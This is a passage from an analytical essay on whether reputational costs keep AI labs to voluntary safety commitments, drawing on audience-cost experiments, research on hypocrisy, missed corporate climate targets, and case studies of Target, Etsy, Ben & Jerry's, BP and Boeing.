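The figures from Levy and colleagues fit that conclusion. Among participants who did not read about new information, approval averaged 52% for consistent presidents and 35% for inconsistent ones, a gap of 17 points. It averaged 46% for presidents who promised to stay out and 41% for those who made a threat, a gap of 5 points. A president who backs down from a threat therefore loses 17 points for inconsistency and 5 for having made the threat, or 22 in total. A president who breaks a promise to stay out also loses 17 points for inconsistency but gains 5 for not having made a threat, a net loss of 12. Levy and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference. Participants may have assumed that a president who changed course to send troops had learned something new, or they may have taken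 "stay out" to mean "stay out for now".

For a lab, too, the penalty for retreat depends on what each audience thought of the original promise. An investor who never liked the pause might think less of the lab for being inconsistent but be glad the promise was gone. A safety researcher who wanted the pause would dislike both the inconsistency and the new policy. People who valued the commitment for its own sake are therefore the most likely to punish a retreat.

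A promise to pause most resembles the president's promise to stay out, because breaking either one means going ahead after promising to hold back. The evidence of a penalty is weaker for this kind of breach. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) reports a summer 2021 replication of the study by Levy and colleagues. Participants again punished presidents who backed down from threats, but they were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who behaved consistently.

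On the other hand, a well-drafted if-then commitment, like the threat, specifies what will trigger action. Levy and colleagues think this specificity may have made it easier for participants to recognize and punish a broken threat. If they are right, a lab that names the capability and the safeguard in advance exposes itself to a larger penalty than one that promises only to be careful. That would support the previous section's assumption that clear promises bind more tightly than vague ones, although Levy and colleagues did not test it by varying how precisely the president spoke.

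### When a good reason excuses a retreat

In some versions of the story, participants read that the president had received new information about whether getting involved was in America's interests, and that military experts agreed with the new course. These details nearly eliminated the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out. They also turned the 22-point penalty for backing down from a threat into a 14-point gain, compared with never making the threat.

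According to Levy and colleagues, 39% of participants in an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down because of new information, compared with 33% for a president who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments, a good reason could remove the penalty for backing down, but only the later one gave clear evidence that it can leave a leader better off.

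A good reason for breaking a promise can even reverse the incentive to keep it. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out that the penalty for backing down from a threat matters only relative to the political penalty for carrying it out, which Tomz had not measured. They ran two large survey experiments to compare the two. Results from Levy and colleagues show why the comparison matters. Once a president had made a threat, 53% of participants approved of carrying it out and 29% approved of backing down without explanation, so sending the troops was the more popular choice. But 65% approved of backing down in response to new information, which made retreating more popular than carrying out the threat.

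A lab that wants to drop a commitment therefore has an incentive to find a reason, and it can usually find one because evaluations produce surprising results, competitors release new models, and governments change their policies. The experiments give some support to the idea that a reasoned public explanation, such as the one Anthropic gave when it removed its pause commitment, reduces the damage to a lab that retreats. PoliSciData's *When Politicians Flip, Elite Explanations Can Reduce Public Backlash* reports a similar finding from Joshua Robison's research on politicians who change their positions.

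But a lab would probably benefit less from its explanation than the president did. The story presented the new information as fact, so participants had no reason to doubt it. A lab has to argue its own case to people who know that it stands to profit. Agreement from outside experts might help. In a smaller follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty, the intelligence slightly more. They did not test what happens when experts publicly disagree with the decision, as they often do about AI safety.

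The content of the reason probably matters as well. A president who cites new information implies that the original position was sensible at the time. A lab can say the same if it discovers that a test it promised to run does not measure what it was supposed to. A lab that retreats because of competition will find this harder to say, because it could foresee when it promised to pause that its rivals might not. Its critics can then ask why it made the promise at all.

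Researchers disagree about whether audiences care more about a leader's competence or honesty. Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis argue that people mainly judge whether a leader achieves the outcome they wanted or expected. In one of their experiments, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. In another, American participants also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, even though those leaders had not put America's reputation at risk. Nomikos concludes that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so a fall in approval does not show that people are protecting their country's credibility.

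Levy and colleagues came to a different view after asking participants follow-up questions. Worries that other countries would not believe future American promises explained much of the penalty, while judgements of the president's competence had a more limited and uneven effect. Nomikos and Sambanis provide somewhat stronger evidence on this point because they also varied what participants expected, by telling them whether Pentagon advisers thought an intervention would succeed. When success seemed likely, participants thought less of a president who stayed out, so the extra penalty for making a threat and backing down was smaller.

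If people care mainly about competence, a lab could drop a safety commitment with little damage to its reputation as long as its products kept improving and nothing went wrong. The penalty would come after an accident, when people could see that the retreat had been a mistake. That would give a lab some reason to avoid accidents, but not much reason to keep a promise it considered unnecessary. If people care more about credibility, a retreat should hurt the lab's reputation immediately, because people would trust its next promise less.

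### Hypocrisy as a false signal

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people dislike hypocrites for gaining an undeserved reputation by misleading others about how they behave. Other possible explanations are that people dislike hypocrites for being inconsistent, being weak-willed, or doing what they know to be wrong.

*We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the first of five studies, in which 619 participants each read four stories about possible wrongdoing, such as a student cheating in a chemistry exam or an athlete taking banned drugs. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they had no information about what that character did. In a second study, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than denying it did.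 But in a third study, participants judged a character who had illegally downloaded music more harshly for having condemned the practice than for having falsely denied doing it.

A lab that criticizes the recklessness of its competitors may likewise gain more trust than one that only describes its own precautions, and lose more if it turns out to behave as they do. Anthropic is more exposed to this risk than most labs, because its founding story includes an implied criticism of OpenAI.

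The fourth study bears most directly on how a lab should word its commitments. Participants judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. The fifth study ruled out that people simply reward confession. Participants did not forgive characters who admitted to an unrelated but equally serious wrongdoing, apparently because the admission did not correct the false impression they had given.

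By this reasoning, a lab could avoid most of the penalty for hypocrisy by admitting in advance that it might not pause if competitors were close behind. Being frank about something else, such as a security breach or a flawed product, would not make up for a misleading statement about pausing.

Such candour may also have a drawback, however. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied the moral stances people take on honesty. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they conclude that hypocrisy has negative consequences but that admitting to moral nuance is even worse. The apparent conflict with Jordan and colleagues arises because the two groups examined different admissions. An honest hypocrite upholds a strict standard and confesses to falling short of it, whereas a person who admits to nuance says that the standard itself has exceptions.

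An escape clause is closer to an admission of nuance, since it states when the lab thinks it would be right not to pause. If people react to companies as they do to individuals, a lab that publishes such a clause will get less credit at first than one that makes an absolute promise it may later break. Customers and recruits would then be encouraging the kind of promise most likely to be broken. A lab could instead say that pausing would be right but that it might not pause, though few companies would want to put that in a policy.

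Experiments on how consumers judge companies suggest that timing matters too. In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) gave consumers conflicting information about a company's statements on social responsibility and its conduct. The company seemed more hypocritical when its statement came before the conduct than when it came afterwards. A safety commitment has to come before the conduct it is meant to govern. A lab that promised to be careful and fell short might therefore seem more hypocritical than one that announced safety principles only after releasing a model, even if both took the same precautions.

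### From disapproval to lost business

None of these experiments concerned an AI company, and participants gave up nothing by disapproving of a character in a story. Customers who stop using Claude, however, have to rewrite software and retrain staff, and employees who resign may give up valuable shares.

Whether people act on their disapproval can matter more than the disapproval itself. When the president in the experiment by Levy and colleagues backed down without explanation, approval fell from 51% to 29%, a relative drop of about 43%. If a lab lost its safety premium in the same proportion, *λ* in the formula from the previous section would be 0.43. With a premium of $100 million a quarter, a *δ* of 0.95 and a 90% chance that people notice the retreat and blame the lab, the lab would keep its promise unless breaking it was worth more than about $735 million. If only one in ten of the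 disappointed customers actually left, that threshold would fall to about $74 million.

Even the 90% chance of notice and blame may be too high. The experimenters told every participant about the breach, in a few sentences that contained little else. Real customers may miss the news of a retreat, or receive it along with information about prices, performance and competitors. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) repeated a range of survey experiments with different amounts of background. It found that making a scenario explicitly hypothetical did not substantially change the results, but that adding context weakened the effects. The penalties in short, simple stories are therefore probably larger than they would be in a real market.

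Experiments on ordinary citizens may still indicate how investors, officials and researchers, whom a lab worries about more than the general public, would judge a broken promise. Kertzer (2022) combined 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists had overstated the differences between the two groups. A lab's admirers might also disapprove of a broken promise, particularly if they joined the company because of its promises. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a study of political polarization, notes that earlier research consistently found that people, whichever party they support, disapprove of leaders who damage their country's credibility.

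A lab is deterred by the penalty its managers expect, which may differ from the real one. Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the American public, and found that the elites systematically misjudged what the public wanted. Managers who overestimate how much customers care about a safety promise will resist more pressure to break it than the real penalty justifies. They are likely to lower their estimate once a rival has broken a similar promise and lost few customers.

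## Studies of companies that missed or dropped public pledges

Companies miss public targets often enough for researchers to measure what happens to those companies afterwards. Climate targets are a good place to start because companies set them voluntarily, with a number and a date.

### Climate targets that disappeared

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, tracks what happened to the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set themselves for 2020. Its data come from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures.

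| What the company reported | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It met the target | 633 | 61% |
| It missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome | 320 | 31% |

The 320 companies in the last row had stopped reporting progress or moved the goal to a later date. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the airline Finnair as an example of a vanishing target. In 2017 Finnair said it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. In 2020 Finnair left the target out of its financial statements, and it had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

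Of the 320 vanished targets, the researchers could check 117 that called for a cut in absolute emissions. They found that 63% of the companies would have missed these targets. If the same rate held for all 320, about 200 companies missed their targets without saying so, more than twice as many as admitted missing theirs.

Even the 88 companies that admitted failure to CDP rarely drew attention to it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged the failure in their reports, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about it. News outlets covered three of the failures, all at companies that had acknowledged them in their own reports, and none of the targets that had disappeared.

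Lu and colleagues also found that share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly when companies missed their targets. The companies did not receive significantly worse environmental ratings or media sentiment, or face significantly more pressure from shareholder proposals. New targets, by contrast, got wide coverage, and rating agencies viewed them favorably.

This does not show that investors would be indifferent to a failure they knew about. They may have expected these failures, and a modest effect would be hard to detect among 88 companies. Lu and colleagues think that low public awareness may explain the lack of consequences. In the earlier formula, that would mean a very low *q*, the chance of notice and blame. If *q* were only 3 in 88, the rate of press coverage here, the gain needed to make breaking the clear promise worthwhile would fall from $1,026 million to about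 $39 million. A frontier lab attracts far more scrutiny than a typical company in this sample, so its *q* is probably much higher, at least for its best-known commitments.

Not every company retreated, even though the penalties were weak. More than half reported meeting their targets. DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* cites an analysis of over 4,000 companies by the accounting firm PwC, which found that 37% had raised their climate ambitions and 16% had scaled them back. Some of these promises may have been easy to keep, and keeping an easy promise does not show that concern for its reputation would make a company keep a difficult one. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute told Columbia News Service that such commitments are often modest.

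### A pledge too vague to break

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies, pledging to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, tested whether the pledge was real or mostly for show. They collected more than 600 documents covering the two years after the statement from the 128 public American companies that had signed.

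A change could appear in a company's governance guidelines, which set out whose interests its directors serve. Of the 128 companies, 105 updated their guidelines during the two years. Only nine changed the language about the company's purpose, while 57 kept language that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests that mentioned no one else's.

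Some shareholders tried to hold the signatories to the statement by filing proposals at 26 of the companies about how they were carrying it out. All 26 opposed the proposals, and most replied that signing had not required them to change anything. The Business Roundtable similarly describes the statement on its website as a better expression of how the best chief executives had long run their companies. On that reading, a company could hardly break the pledge, because it had promised nothing new.

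Bebchuk and Tallarita studied documents rather than wages or working conditions, and a company can treat its staff better without rewriting its guidelines. Still, their findings illustrate how a company can avoid being held to a vague promise even when somebody checks. An AI lab's general claim to put safety first resembles the Roundtable statement, while an if-then commitment that names a test and a safeguard is closer to an emissions target, because outsiders can at least show that a company missed it.

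### When a good reputation raises the penalty

Car recalls make a failure hard to hide, so they are a better test of how a company's reputation affects buyers' reactions once they know about the failure. Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The liability of good reputation*, used recalls in the American car industry to compare two theories. Buyers may expect more of a well-regarded manufacturer and so be more disappointed by a defect, or they may trust it enough to overlook one. Rhee and Haunschild found that well-regarded manufacturers suffered a larger market penalty.

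In *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, Rhee (2009) found that carmakers with middling reputations were the worst at reducing defects. Those with strong reputations did better, which fits the idea that companies try harder to avoid defects when they have a good reputation to protect. But those with weak reputations also did better, perhaps because they were trying to repair them.

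A good reputation can also attract people who look for failures. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that activists were more likely to target companies that had cultivated a socially responsible image. King and McDonnell suggest that bad behaviour stands out more at such companies, and that activists get more publicity by criticizing a famous name. A safety identity could therefore raise *q* for a lab, although a company does not always lose customers when activists call for a boycott.

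In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists most often target companies that have been either very receptive or very resistant to earlier demands. They tested this on 300 large companies over fifteen years. If this applies to AI, a lab that listens to its safety critics will hear from them more often than one that responds lukewarmly. That attention would help hold the lab to its promises, but it would also give other labs a reason not to imitate it.

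### When a good record softens it

An opposing theory holds that good conduct works like insurance. Godfrey (2005) argues in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* that a company builds goodwill by giving to good causes, and that people then judge it less harshly when something goes wrong.

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested this by looking at how share prices responded to bad news, such as legal action against a company. Socially responsible activities aimed at society at large protected shareholders, but those aimed at the company's trading partners did not. By analogy, a lab might earn more protection from safety research it gives away than from security features it sells to banks.

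*Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) examined environmental news about American companies in the *Wall Street Journal* from 1980 to 2009. For 156 reports of harm, such as a release of hazardous waste, the company's share price fell over two days by an average of 0.65% relative to what the wider market would have led investors to expect. Part of the fall presumably reflected clean-up and legal costs rather than damage to the company's reputation.

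Companies with better environmental records lost less. Flammer used two indexes, which gave each company up to seven points for environmental strengths and up to seven for concerns. Each extra point for strengths reduced the loss by about 0.26 percentage points, and each extra point for concerns increased it by about 0.29. These estimates come from only 47 events, and the evidence for the effect of strengths is statistically weak.

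If the insurance theory is right about AI labs, a safety identity could make it easier for a lab to retreat from some commitments, which is the opposite of what a commitment device is supposed to do. A lab that had been careful for years could drop an inconvenient promise and rely on the goodwill it had already earned to soften the reaction.

Both sets of findings may be right, because King and McDonnell studied the image that companies projected, while Flammer used ratings of what companies had done. An image raises expectations, but Flammer argues that a good record reassures investors that a harmful event is "an anomaly rather than a pattern". That is easier to believe of an accident, such as a leaking pipe, than of a policy that a company deliberately rewrote. None of these studies compared accidents with deliberate reversals, but the reasoning suggests that Anthropic's record would protect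 it much less when it removed its pause commitment than when it finished a round of tests three days late. A deliberate reversal also looks more like hypocrisy, which people in the experiments punished because it created a false impression.

Expectations also change over time. In Flammer's data, the average fall after news of environmental harm grew from 0.42% in the 1980s, which was not statistically significant, to 1.12% in the 2000s. Over the same period, the average gain after good environmental news shrank from 1.19% to 0.68%. Flammer attributes both trends to growing pressure on companies to protect the environment. If caution became normal among AI labs, each lab would probably gain less by announcing a new safeguard and lose more by abandoning an old one.

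### Target's retreat on diversity

Target is an unusually well-documented case of how customers respond when a company openly drops a promise. The American retailer had publicly committed to inclusive hiring and to buying from a wider range of suppliers. On 24 January 2025, it announced that it was ending its diversity goals.

Outsiders could follow the reaction week by week because the data firm Placer.ai estimates visits to shops. Retail Brew (2025) reported that visits to Target were between 5% and 11.8% higher than a year earlier in the first four weeks of 2025. In the three weeks after the announcement, they were 4%, 8.6% and 3.9% lower than a year earlier. Black clergy organized a boycott for Lent, and Fortune (2025) reported that more than 150,000 people joined. Newman (2025) reported in *Target's foot traffic fell for the fourth month in a row* that, by mid-June, visits had fallen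 in 16 of the previous 18 weeks.

Fewer visits seem to have meant lower sales. People of Color in Tech's *Target Is Still Struggling To Recover From Boycotts Over DEI Retreat* (2025) reports that changes in Target's visits differed from changes in its revenue by only 1.2 percentage points on average over five quarters. The next table gives Target's comparable sales, which leave out recently opened shops. The figures for the first half of 2025 come from CRDN's *Target Reeling from Ending Its Diversity and Inclusion Business Outreach?* and the rest from D'Innocenzio's *Target reports strongest quarterly sales gain in five years* (2026). The last column combines the two annual changes.

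| Quarter | Change in 2025 | Change in 2026 | Change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3.8% | +5.6% | +1.6% |
| Second | −1.9% | +3.8% | +1.8% |
| Third | −2.7% | +5.6% | +2.7% |

In March 2025, visits to Target fell by 6.5% while visits to Costco, a rival that kept its diversity programmes, rose by 7.5%, according to Fortune's *Target's foot traffic keeps falling amid boycotts and slashed DEI efforts* (2025). Walmart, which like Target had cut back its programmes but faced a less organized boycott, also lost visits in the weeks after Target's announcement. One would expect this pattern if shoppers were punishing retailers that retreated.

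The same pattern could also appear if shoppers were short of money and preferred Costco's prices. Placer.ai told Quartz that the weather and the economy could have contributed to Target's decline, and EMARKETER points to weaker spending on non-essential goods. Target's sales had also been slumping since the pandemic. The boycott probably did some damage, given how quickly visits fell and how long they stayed down, but the data cannot show how much of the decline it caused.

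The recovery is just as hard to interpret. D'Innocenzio attributes it to new products, faster delivery and lower prices under a chief executive who took over in February 2026. Target may also have won some people back by making amends. AllMind's *The national Target boycott may be fizzling* reports that the company recommitted to a $2 billion pledge to Black-owned businesses, though some shoppers said they would not return. Sales could have recovered because old customers came back or because new ones replaced them. Because these figures are in dollars, higher prices could also explain some or all of the two-year growth.

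Suppose, though, that the whole decline was a penalty and lasted about a year. A lab whose customers forgave it that quickly would have as little to lose from breaking a commitment as one that expected its reputation to stop mattering within a year. Even a large initial penalty may therefore do little to deter managers who expect it to fade.

### What determines the penalty

A penalty depends first on whether anyone checks the pledge. Lu and colleagues propose that companies announce the results of their climate targets on a fixed date, as they do with earnings, and that monitoring groups pay special attention to targets that disappear. AI labs could similarly report each year on every commitment they have made, including those they have dropped. A missing entry would then alert outsiders to a retreat they might otherwise overlook.

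When outsiders do little checking of their own, a company that announces it is dropping a pledge can draw more criticism than one that drops it quietly. Target announced its reversal, which gave the organizers of a boycott a date and a decision to object to. The companies whose climate targets vanished gave journalists nothing to report. Similarly, a lab that keeps a public log of its changes, as Anthropic does, gives its critics material that a more secretive lab withholds. Regular outside checks would reduce this disadvantage by exposing the secretive lab's changes as well.

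Even customers who object to a breach need another company to buy from. Target's shoppers could buy many of the same goods at Costco, which had kept its programmes. A business that left Anthropic over a weakened safety policy could buy a capable model from OpenAI or Google, but it might struggle to find one from a lab with stronger commitments, because Anthropic led the scoring by Stelling and colleagues. Employees have more choice, because they can also leave for a university, a government institute or an independent evaluator.

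A pledge depends less on pressure from customers or staff if breaking it costs the company money directly. Stefan Reichelstein, an emeritus professor of accounting at Stanford, told Columbia News Service that emissions targets become more credible where companies pay a significant price for carbon. A company that misses its target there has to pay for the extra emissions even if the public doesn't notice.

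## Five mission-branded companies under competitive pressure

Etsy, Ben & Jerry's, BP, Boeing and Patagonia all became known for something besides making money, such as protecting the environment or building safe aircraft. Unlike share prices and sales figures, their histories show who tried to stop a retreat and what power those people had. But they are a poor guide to how often such identities fail. The sample is small, and journalists have little reason to write about companies that quietly keep expensive promises. These five are famous largely because of what went wrong or, in Patagonia's case, because its owners did something unusual.

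### Etsy gives up its certificate

Etsy runs an online marketplace for handmade goods. In 2012 the nonprofit B Lab certified it as a B Corp, a label for companies that pass B Lab's review of their social and environmental impact. People often confuse this label with the public benefit corporation, which is Anthropic's legal form. As Gunther explains in *B Corporations, at a crossroads* (2017), certification is voluntary and comes from a private body. Converting to a public benefit corporation requires a shareholder vote and creates duties under state law.

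B Lab required certified Delaware companies to become public benefit corporations within four years of the state's law taking effect, or within two years of certification if that was later (quoted in Posner 2015). It argued that a mission with legal backing would be more likely to survive new managers, investors and owners.

Union Square Ventures, one of Etsy's investors, explained in its post *B Corporation* that Delaware did not yet offer the public benefit corporation form when Etsy was certified. The state introduced the form in August 2013, which gave Etsy about 20 months to convert while it was still private. Etsy was still an ordinary Delaware corporation when it went public in April 2015, according to The Race to the Bottom's *The Curious Case of Etsy*.

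Critics soon attacked Etsy for using an Irish tax arrangement that they thought unworthy of a B Corp. Etsy kept the arrangement despite the criticism, according to Stanford GSB's teaching case *Etsy*. Investors had more influence. In 2017 the investment firm Black-and-White Capital urged the company to consider selling itself, and two larger firms, TPG and Dragoneer, disclosed stakes of 4.3% and 3.7% and pressed for similar steps. Market Realist's *Etsy in 2017* (2018) reports that Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut 230 jobs that year, or 22% of its staff.

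In November 2017 Etsy's new chief executive confirmed that the company would not become a benefit corporation and would therefore lose its certification. EcommerceBytes' *Etsy Gives Up B Corp Status to Maintain Corporate Structure* reproduces the statement, in which the company called conversion "a complicated, and untested process for existing public companies" and said it had been announcing this position for a year. This suggests that Etsy had doubts about converting before the investors' campaign.

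The social mission may not have caused the financial trouble that brought in the activists. NextBillion's *Etsy made mistakes* (2017) argues that Etsy's commitment to social responsibility was not one of those mistakes. But dropping the certificate seems to have done the new managers little harm. In 2018 the value of goods sold on the site rose by about a fifth, even though Etsy raised its commission from 3.5% to 5%. Thousands of sellers went on strike in 2022, but over another increase in commission.

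B Lab enforced its rule, but it could only take away a label. An organization that grades AI labs is in a similar position if it can only withdraw a good grade.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

The founders of Ben & Jerry's got much stronger protection when they sold their ice cream company to Unilever, a consumer goods group, in 2000. The merger agreement gave an independent board primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief for one side of the later dispute, sets out the main terms. The board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and licensing. Independent directors held most of the seats and chose their own successors, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of them requested it in writing.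 The brief quotes Ronald Soiefer, a Unilever lawyer at the time, as saying of the board, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The arrangement seems to have worked for about two decades. According to the brief, the board prevented a Vermont factory from closing and resisted cheaper ingredients. The charitable foundation that Unilever funded under the agreement gave money to Migrant Justice, a farmworkers' group, while the group was campaigning against Ben & Jerry's. The company responded by setting up a human rights programme that farmworkers had designed, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026).

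In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its parent company, Unilever, then arranged to sell the brand's rights there to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, and Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever to stop the sale (Fortune, 2022). They settled in December 2022. According to the brief, Unilever agreed to respect the authority of Ben & Jerry's board, give $5 million to groups the board's chair would choose, and pay $20 million over at least ten years to a company that supports Palestinian farmers.

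The independent directors sued again in 2024, after the settlement, accusing Unilever of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who worked with the board. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025.

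On 6 December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. According to the brief, Magnum had assured investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Within ten days Magnum introduced new rules for directors, including a retroactive nine-year term limit. By late January six of the eight board members were gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The directors called this a purge. Unilever's position is that it was a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

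In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The central finding was that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue" on the company's behalf (Inklebarger 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). The contract gave the directors authority over the mission but not the standing to defend most of that authority in court. They can still pursue the missed payments and challenge the new eligibility rules, so they may yet show that Magnum acted unlawfully.

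Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights and free speech, and announced plans to replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, the other founder, told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had appointed the directors improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The old foundation expects to suspend its work at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court. Magnum blames the trustees, saying they ignored an audit that found conflicts of interest. The foundation says the audit found no wrongdoing.

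Customers do not appear to have stopped buying Ben & Jerry's in large numbers over any of this. The brand grew by more than 9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). Magnum as a whole grew by 9.6%, excluding currency effects and acquisitions, according to *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum* (Neerman, 2026). A large boycott would probably have left Ben & Jerry's well behind Magnum's other brands, although it might have grown even faster without the dispute.

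The $25 million settlement was a more definite cost. It amounts to at most 2.5% of the brand's annual revenue, which exceeds $1 billion, and Unilever could spread most of it over a decade. Magnum may also lose the brand. In October 2026 the founders were discussing a plan to separate it from Magnum and give employees shares, according to KSL's *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive*, but nobody has announced a deal.

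Some of the mission has survived. The current chief executive, Jochanan Senf, told Brady about work on refugee support in Britain and a European campaign called "Love Not Hate". Cohen says the question is whether the brand will "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". An AI lab could retreat similarly, by still funding popular safety research after dropping the one commitment that might delay a product.

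### BP's promise to produce less oil

BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, adopted a sunburst logo and the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" in 2000. The slogan set no target, so BP could keep investing mainly in oil and gas without clearly breaking a promise. BP left the solar business in 2011, a year after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill. The disaster cost BP more than $60 billion.

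In August 2020 BP made a promise that outsiders could check. It would cut oil and gas production by 40% by 2030 and increase low-carbon investment tenfold (*From International Oil Company To Integrated Energy Company*). Chief executive Bernard Looney told staff that BP would "no longer be predominantly a hydrocarbon company", according to a note BP published. The company then weakened the production target twice. The output figures in the next table come from S&P Global (2020), Argus Media and Business Recorder's *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift*. The last column compares each target with BP's actual 2024 output of 2.36 million barrels of oil equivalent a day.

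| When BP set the target | Daily output planned for 2030 | Compared with 2024 output |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 1.5 million barrels | −36% |
| February 2023 | 2 million barrels | −15% |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels | −3% to +6% |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made oil and gas more profitable, and BP's share price had fallen behind its rival Shell's. By early 2025 the activist investor Elliott had built a stake of about 5% in BP. BP then cut its planned spending on low-carbon and other "transition" businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, according to Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* (2025). Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, called the new strategy "a radical shift". But BP also said it had cut emissions by more than it expected, TerraDaily reports.

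TerraDaily also reports that BP's shares fell by 1.7% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors were punishing a broken promise. BP had also told investors to expect smaller share buybacks, and some had wanted a bigger change of direction. When BP first lowered the production target in 2023, on the same day it announced record profits, its shares rose by about 8%.

At BP's annual meeting in April 2025, about 24% of votes went against the chairman, Helge Lund, after the fund manager Legal & General complained that shareholders had not been allowed to vote on the new climate strategy. But Lund had already said he would leave, and other investors may have opposed him because they thought BP had abandoned its old strategy too slowly. Auchincloss left in December 2025, so retreating did not save the jobs of the managers who carried it out.

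A clear target made each retreat easy to see but did not prevent it. Shareholders were the only outsiders who could replace BP's directors, and most of them seem to have preferred more oil and gas.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's reputation rested on engineering. Some pilots and passengers used to say, "If it's not Boeing, I'm not going." Airlines trusted the company to build safe planes, and the law required it to show regulators that its planes were safe, but it had not made a voluntary commitment like those of the AI labs.

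In December 2010, Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, with engines that cut fuel use by about 15%. The following July, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer, but decided to create the 737 MAX by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

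The larger engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The company had a financial reason to avoid changes that would require pilots to train in a simulator. A congressional investigation published in 2020 found that Boeing had agreed to discount Southwest Airlines' planes by $1 million each if regulators demanded such training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

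Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the plane, and it stayed out of service in the United States for more than 20 months. Boeing's commercial aircraft deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019. The direct costs were about $20 billion, and the board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg.

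That was far more than Boeing could have saved on pilot training, but a manager who put the chance of a $20 billion loss at 1%, for example, would count it as only $200 million. Boeing's managers may not have made even that calculation. They probably thought the plane was safe, and the company retreated from good engineering through many technical and commercial decisions, none of which it had to announce as a change in values.

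The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have kept the plane on the ground from the start. But it had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees, and it did not understand how powerful MCAS had become. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. An AI regulator or auditor would have the same weakness if it could block a release but relied on the lab to report dangerous test results.

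Even after the crashes, airlines could do little to punish Boeing by buying elsewhere, because Airbus was the only other large supplier and had a long waiting list. The owner of British Airways announced a plan to buy 200 MAX aircraft in June 2019, while the plane was still grounded. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and investigators found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Yet in 2025 Boeing won more net orders than Airbus.

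### Patagonia gives away its shares

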